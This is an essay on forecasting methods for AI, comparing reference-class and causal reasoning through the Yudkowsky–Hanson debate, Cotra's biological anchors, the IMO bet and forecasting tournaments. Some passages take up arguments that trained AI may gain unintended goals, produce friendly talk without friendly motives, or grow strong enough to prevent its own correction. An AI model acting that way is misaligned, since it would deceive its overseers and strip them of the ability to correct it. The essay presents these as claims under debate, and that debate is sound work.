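In a 2010 LessWrong post, "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable", taw classed belief in a coming singularity with other beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is about to arrive, and said such beliefs had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky answered in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* by comparing the exchange to tennis, with each side hitting back a different reference class. If he had to play, he would class self-improving AI with two other great changes in how designs come about: the origin of life, and the point at which humans began to design things alongside evolution. The lesson would be that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too cautious.

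Each player can also claim afterwards to have been right. If one AI shoots ahead of everyone else, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they'll say that the change resembled farming, and if nothing happens, that the predictions about AI resembled the failed prophecies in the Book of Daniel. If people can choose a class after the event to match any outcome, that class didn't help them predict the outcome beforehand.

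Yudkowsky's remedy was to remove the labels and list the facts. For homework, the list might contain well over a hundred cases in which a student planned to finish about nine days early but finished one or two days early. If another student promises to finish eight days early, the list is strong evidence that they will finish one day early. For AI, the list would contain only the doubling times of a few growth eras.

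In the comments, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views form a continuum. He described outside views as using features whose value is widely known, and inside views as using more internal features and longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing how well different abstractions had worked for the people who used them. Yudkowsky preferred to compare the bare facts, and thought that on that basis we could learn little about self-improving AI from farming.

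They disagreed in the same way about contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was the record of previous contacts. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead plot how contacts had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and conclude that aliens would be extremely peaceful. He suspected that in such cases people choose the conclusion first and then look for a reference class to support it.

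Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a compromise in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). A forecaster could combine several reference classes, giving more weight to whichever predicts best, and then adjust the result for what is known about the particular case. A visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might similarly combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. Muehlhauser also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", so that nobody would mistake one reference class for the only one.

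Weighting several reference classes protects a forecaster from relying entirely on one bad comparison, but forecasters can still disagree about the weights. If one class implies a 60 percent chance of a new growth era and another implies no chance, a forecaster who puts 80 percent of the weight on the first gets 48 percent, and one who puts 20 percent on it gets 12 percent. Someone choosing a restaurant can learn the weights from earlier meals, but there are no earlier arrivals of machine intelligence to learn them from.

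### A rule for telling a class from an analogy

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than Kahneman's method. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included a forecast of AI based on the computing power of brains. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He advised people to stop using either term and name the method they meant.

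Yudkowsky worried in the discussion that people would switch to calling everything "reference class forecasting". To prevent this, he offered the rule that a forecaster is making an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. Kokotajlo amended the post to reflect this and added that a proper reference class also needs a larger sample.

Hanson's growth series has too few cases to meet the sample-size requirement. Whether it also fails Yudkowsky's rule depends on which features one compares. The transitions to farming and industry differed in what people produced and how fast ideas spread, but in both, humans did all the inventing and each new worker took years to grow up. Machines that do mental work and can be copied in a factory would change both of these facts. In these respects AI differs more from farming and industry than they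 differ from each other, so Hanson's forecast is an analogy.

If the class also includes the first animal brains and the first humans, as Hanson's longer list did, its members differ so much that AI no longer stands out clearly. A more mixed class therefore satisfies the rule more easily, but gives less reason to expect the next speed-up to be 60- to 250-fold. Hanson could also say that what matters is a sudden rise in the growth rate, which all the cases would share. A forecaster must already have some idea of what makes growth speed up to decide which differences count, and Yudkowsky's rule exposes that assumption without showing whether it is correct.

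Another participant thought the rule marked only a difference of degree. Even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from past years has to decide that the years are alike, and whether to count the last ten, all of adult life or childhood too. Yudkowsky had accepted much of this in *The Outside View's Domain*, where confidence falls gradually as the cases grow less alike. Plato worries there that every software manager will claim their project differs from other projects as much as a cat differs from a human. Phaecrinon replies that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. But he adds that a prediction from many humans to one cat is less reliable than a prediction to another human, and that overlooking such differences is a standard bias too. If the difference is one of degree, a forecaster should widen the range of expected outcomes as the cases diverge, and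 need not discard the old cases at some fixed point.

Other readers defended the term "outside view". One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post wrote that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that asking what someone means is better than banning the word. Another agreed that the term had made Hanson's growth argument sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but stood by the stronger version. LessWrong writers were still linking to the post in 2026, in a January defence of Yudkowsky's views on AI risk and in a June post called "P(doom) is a Dumb Meme".

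### Yudkowsky's own comparison with evolution

Critics have raised the same objection against Yudkowsky. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone, and they rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar before ice cream existed, and we now like ice cream. They argue that training will likewise give AIs preferences that their makers neither intended nor foresaw. A LessWrong post, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this step "barely justified".

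The comparison is an analogy by Yudkowsky's own rule. Humans are one case, and the book's other example, the peacock with its tail, also came about through natural selection among genes. Companies train AI by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a small change to each number in a network would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the numbers. AI therefore differs from both in the process that is supposed to produce the stray preferences. One example is still enough to prove that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, but not to show how often this happens.

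Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that the difference in process undermines the conclusion. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, so it has only coarse control over what the animal comes to want. Gradient descent acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. They thought gradient descent was more like human learning, in which people taught as children that lending at interest is immoral predictably come to believe it.

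Their alternative is also an analogy by Yudkowsky's rule, since human learners resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI, but it matches the mechanism more closely. Barnett had earlier complained that people choose such comparisons for the picture they create. Someone who likens AI to a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to attack its owner could as easily have chosen a golden retriever. He recommended collecting all the relevant examples, whichever conclusion they support. Some readers replied that analogies are a quick way to find where two people's assumptions differ, and that Barnett's own "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends lacked an explicit model.

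Yudkowsky and Soares had already discussed the difference between evolution and gradient descent in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book that they finished in August 2025, but they drew the opposite conclusion. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so evolution had to find compact solutions, and genes that make people genuinely friendly are a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent can store a great many conversational patterns, so it needs this shortcut less and may produce friendly talk without friendliness. They also advised care with biological analogies in general.

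So both sides accept that gradient descent has finer control than evolution does. Barnett and his colleagues infer that this control ties an AI's motives more closely to its training, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer that gradient descent can produce the right behaviour without the right motives. This is the kind of dispute Yudkowsky wanted people to have, because it concerns how a process works. The comparison with evolution no longer helps settle it, since each side appeals to a way AI is different.

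A related dispute concerns how suddenly AI's abilities will grow. Some people expect a "sharp left turn", a jump like the one humans made when their achievements began to exceed anything evolution had built into them. Quintin Pope objected to this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. According to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, he argued that humans leapt ahead when culture allowed them to pass on what they had learned in their lifetimes, and that AI will not make the same leap because its developers already carry over what earlier systems learned. Pope applied Yudkowsky's standard to an argument on Yudkowsky's side by identifying the cause of the human jump and denying that it was present in the case of AI. His conclusion depends on whether he identified the whole cause.

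The comparison with evolution also has trouble meeting Hanson's standard that an abstraction should first prove itself on familiar things. A LessWrong discussion, *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, asked for examples of successful predictions. One respondent pointed out that attackers usually beat defenders when people try to fool AI systems with specially designed inputs, and that arms races are common in evolution too. But people already knew about those attacks, so the example shows that the comparison fits the facts, not that anyone used it to predict them.

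Another post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, argues that evolution is far too broad a reference class. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody should use that fact to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine when there is direct evidence about that war. The same objection applies to Hanson's growth eras. For AI, the direct evidence comes from existing systems, and using it to forecast much stronger ones requires another judgment of similarity. Barnett and colleagues point out that developers made language models more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. They expect many intermediate stages at which developers can keep doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that success in correcting AIs too weak to resist is a good guide to correcting AIs strong enough to prevent it.

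## The second disagreement: which kind of reasoning has forecast AI better

When Yudkowsky defended weak inside views in 2008, he could not name a case where one had beaten an extrapolated trend. By late 2026, people had many more AI forecasts to check, including several of his own.

### Neural networks

"Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" makes three claims about neural networks that readers often treat as one. The mildest is that a machine's resemblance to a brain in one respect is no reason to expect it to think. Yudkowsky also wrote that people who built a network and expected it to think might as well give a computer the shape of a little person and hope it would walk. He made an exception only for a network as similar to a human brain as human brains are to each other. And he wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain how the design would produce intelligence.

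Networks now do work that almost anyone in 2008 would have called thinking. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In September 2026 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he expected never again to prove a theorem because someone needed him to, in a passage that Tabarrok (2026) reprinted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. These networks are far less like a human brain than two human brains are like each other, so the demand for near-identity was wrong as a forecast.

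Yudkowsky's defenders read the sentence as a rule about what we can expect from resemblance alone. That reading fits his other examples better, since aircraft fly even though they resemble birds less than birds resemble each other. But read that way, the sentence only repeats the mildest claim, and nothing in the post suggests he expected networks to succeed for some other reason.

The claim about explanation has failed too. A chip designer can prove in advance that the transistors will add, whereas the developers of a language model can explain the training procedure but cannot derive from it which abilities the model will have. One reader compared these developers to the Montgolfier brothers, who thought that smoke lifted their balloon and flew it anyway. Another pointed out that gradient descent does most of the designing, and that it needs enormous amounts of data and computing power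 because it works without understanding. This fits Yudkowsky's view that building without understanding is inefficient, but he had also said that building this way would not succeed. In another 2008 post he allowed that people could evolve an AI without understanding it, but this exception was too narrow, because gradient descent is a different kind of search that can also succeed without understanding.

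Yudkowsky's mildest claim still holds, because a large network isn't enough by itself. Its makers also need a suitable architecture, a training task that rewards many different skills and enough data. When readers called the claim a straw man, Yudkowsky named Artificial Development, a company that had raised millions of dollars for a brain-like network. But people who took the brain as a hint that networks could learn were right, and under Yudkowsky's rule that hint counted for nothing. They had better grounds than the alchemist with his lemon glaze, because brains do learn by changing the connections between their cells.

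In 2023, people disputed whether the posts were predictions at all. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope cited old remarks by Yudkowsky as explaining why he didn't expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, then added that, more precisely, Yudkowsky was dismissing an argument from the brain. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had only denied that sharing one feature with the brain guarantees sharing its intelligence. Others thought his tone made his scepticism about networks plain. One defender suggested that he might have kept any optimism to himself because he thought networks were dangerous. He may have, but a forecaster can't claim credit for a prediction he never shared, and Yudkowsky did publish the two stronger sentences.

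### Dating AI from the brain

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AI would not have to match the brain's operations per second, because a good design would need far fewer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the debate by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, quotes his rough estimate that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

He returned to the subject in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imagined versions of earlier forecasters. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book predicted human-level AI around 2010. Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, then extended a graph of computing power to find when a supercomputer would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

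Yudkowsky's explanation was that the date depends on three factors, and Moravec knew only one. Let *C*(*t*) be the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) what people know by then about building minds, and *R*(*K*) the computing power they need given that knowledge. AI becomes possible in the first year when *C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)). Moravec could extend a graph of *C*, but Yudkowsky thought that *K* was much harder to measure and that almost nobody knew anything about *R*. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if it were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

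His main target was a much more elaborate estimate that Ajeya Cotra made in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She was forecasting "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander explained her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that an equally capable AI would need ten times as many. Training such an AI takes far more computing than running it, so she made six estimates of the computing that training would require, which are the biological anchors of the title.

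The lowest estimate assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for roughly 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ operations. The highest, 10⁴¹, counts the operations of every nervous system in evolutionary history, assuming 10²⁰ animals alive at once, each performing 10⁵ operations per second, over 10¹⁶ seconds. Three more extrapolate from the measured computation used to train neural networks and give 10³⁰, 10³³ or 10³⁶ operations, depending on how long the AI must work before it learns whether it did well. The last uses the size of the human genome and gives about 10³³. Cotra weighted the six by plausibility and estimated how fast computing prices would fall, algorithms would improve and companies would increase their spending. This gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent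 by 2100.

Unlike Moravec, Cotra put numbers on all three factors. Yudkowsky replied that the numbers applied to one way of building AI, and that researchers would probably find another before 2050. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to what Cotra considered human size, would level off at about the ability people then expected of GPT-4. He also quoted Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, which matched Cotra's date almost exactly. The rule was an outside view, much like the one Hanson proposed in 2005 for predictions of unprecedented events.

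In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared the inputs in Cotra's report with what had happened since. Companies had built giant data centres roughly as she expected, and bigger training runs had kept producing better AI. He found one important break in the trends, in 2024, when models began to use much more computing power while answering. He did not think this amounted to the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had predicted.

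Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Her forecast, like a 2023 revision by Tom Davidson, assumed that better algorithms would make each operation 30 percent more productive every year, but they made it about three times as productive. Effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that both forecasts assumed. Over five years, that compounds to about 140,000-fold growth instead of about 600-fold.

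Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computing needed to match one 2012 program by a factor of 44, halving it about every sixteen months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it seemed a harder problem than a narrow test that many researchers could work on directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra noticed that transformative AI differed from image recognition but adjusted in the wrong direction. Even without the adjustment, halving every sixteen months means a gain of only about 1.7-fold a year.

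When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a date of about 2030. This is good evidence for extending trends. A forecaster who relied on existing methods and measured their growth correctly would have forecast the next five years much better than one who waited for a new paradigm. The choice of anchor mattered less than critics expected. Alexander reports that the most plausible anchor, a human brain learning from tasks that last hours to days, gives almost the same date on its own as all six anchors combined. He could not tell whether this agreement came from sound method or luck.

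The original date failed largely for a reason Yudkowsky had given. He had warned that ignorance of any one factor could ruin the calculation, and most of the error came from the growth of knowledge about algorithms. He was also right that 2052 was probably too late. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime, and the first seems to be happening. But he gave few dates of his own, apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. The corrected model isn't confirmed either, because 2030 has not arrived and Alexander was comparing its date with what people expected in 2026. In November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil still put the median date for full automation of work at 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

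### What came instead of emulations and hand-coded minds

Hanson expected brain emulations to come first, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI, perhaps built by a small team. Instead, large companies trained neural networks in data centres. People write the training procedure for these networks, which acquire most of their skills from data. Yudkowsky came closer on the type of machine, and Hanson on the size of the organisations needed to make it.

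1a3orn went through their book for predictions that events had tested by 2023.

| Question in the debate | What had happened by 2023 | Whom 1a3orn favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Language models had far outperformed it | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before brain emulations? | AI had advanced and emulation remained distant | Yudkowsky, slightly |
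| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Developers routinely reused and even merged trained networks | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Most projects used the same architecture, the transformer | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Progress had depended on rapidly growing computing power | Hanson |
| Can AI do without accumulated human knowledge? | A Go program could, but language models relied on it | Neither |
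| Will a few deep insights be enough? | Progress came mostly from many small improvements | Hanson, on one reading |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had forecast a little better, and that his policy of relying on concepts with a record of successful predictions seemed sound. Hanson reasoned from economics that young technologies start out in many varieties and then converge on a standard design, which makes sharing easier. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw that no two AI designs could share knowledge, and expected this to continue. Yudkowsky was extending a pattern he had observed and Hanson was reasoning about its cause, although they usually described their approaches the other way around.

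The verdict on computing power needs qualifying because algorithms also improved quickly. From 2012 to 2020, researchers doubled the computing they used in training about every six months, which a follower of Yudkowsky would have found very surprising. But in the figures Alexander used for the early 2020s, computing grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so algorithms supplied a little under half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

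The answer to the dispute over human knowledge depends on whether AlphaGo Zero or language models matter more as evidence. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side. Hanson called it very small evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Language models are much more general, and developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

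Yudkowsky maintains that he came out of the debate better. He says GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued to Hanson, but 1a3orn searched the book and could not find him clearly predicting this. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought the review attributed predictions to Hanson that he would not have accepted. Another compared the exercise to astrology, because if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may never have been clear.

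Hanson's successes also came in the domain where Yudkowsky expected economics to work. The researchers sharing and improving networks were human, and the two men disagreed about what happens when machines take over that work. Alexander judged in 2026 that AI improving itself had barely begun to affect the pace of AI progress. According to Patel, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. The record so far is therefore better evidence about how companies develop AI than about foom.

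### The Olympiad odds

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded the odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, though he had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano asked for the stricter wording, which required the AI to be built before the contest.

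Google DeepMind settled the matter in July 2025, when Gemini solved five of the six problems perfectly, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally beforehand and had no other evidence should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of their trust. Because both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about an eighth of a bit, if no AI had won gold.

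Christiano had said beforehand that losing would perhaps raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he did not regard the bet as a test of trend extrapolation, because the Olympiad results had almost no trend to extend. Few people had invested in automatic theorem proving, and neither man had studied the question for long. Yudkowsky therefore deserves credit for being more willing to expect surprises, but the bet is weak evidence about whether reasoning from causes forecasts better than extending a trend.

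Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did much worse on the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results of a 2022 tournament that collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists. The tournament worded the question slightly differently from Christiano, so the comparison is approximate.

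| Forecaster | Chance given to an AI gold medal by 2025 | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |

They also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. This is evidence against trusting a general forecasting record when the subject is AI. It is weaker evidence against outside views, because the results don't show how each person reasoned.

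The tournament's other questions favour a simple kind of outside view. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The forecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

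In AI, even extending the trend could give forecasts that were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own. In March 2025 he had extended existing trends to the end of 2026, and progress was faster than he had projected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well. These leaders knew the most about how the systems worked, which favours an inside view, but they also had access to models that nobody else had seen.

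It is hard to infer long-run accuracy from any of these scores. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Someone choosing between Hanson's 1 percent estimate for foom and Yudkowsky's 10 percent would therefore have learned almost nothing from which one the tournament's best forecasters preferred.
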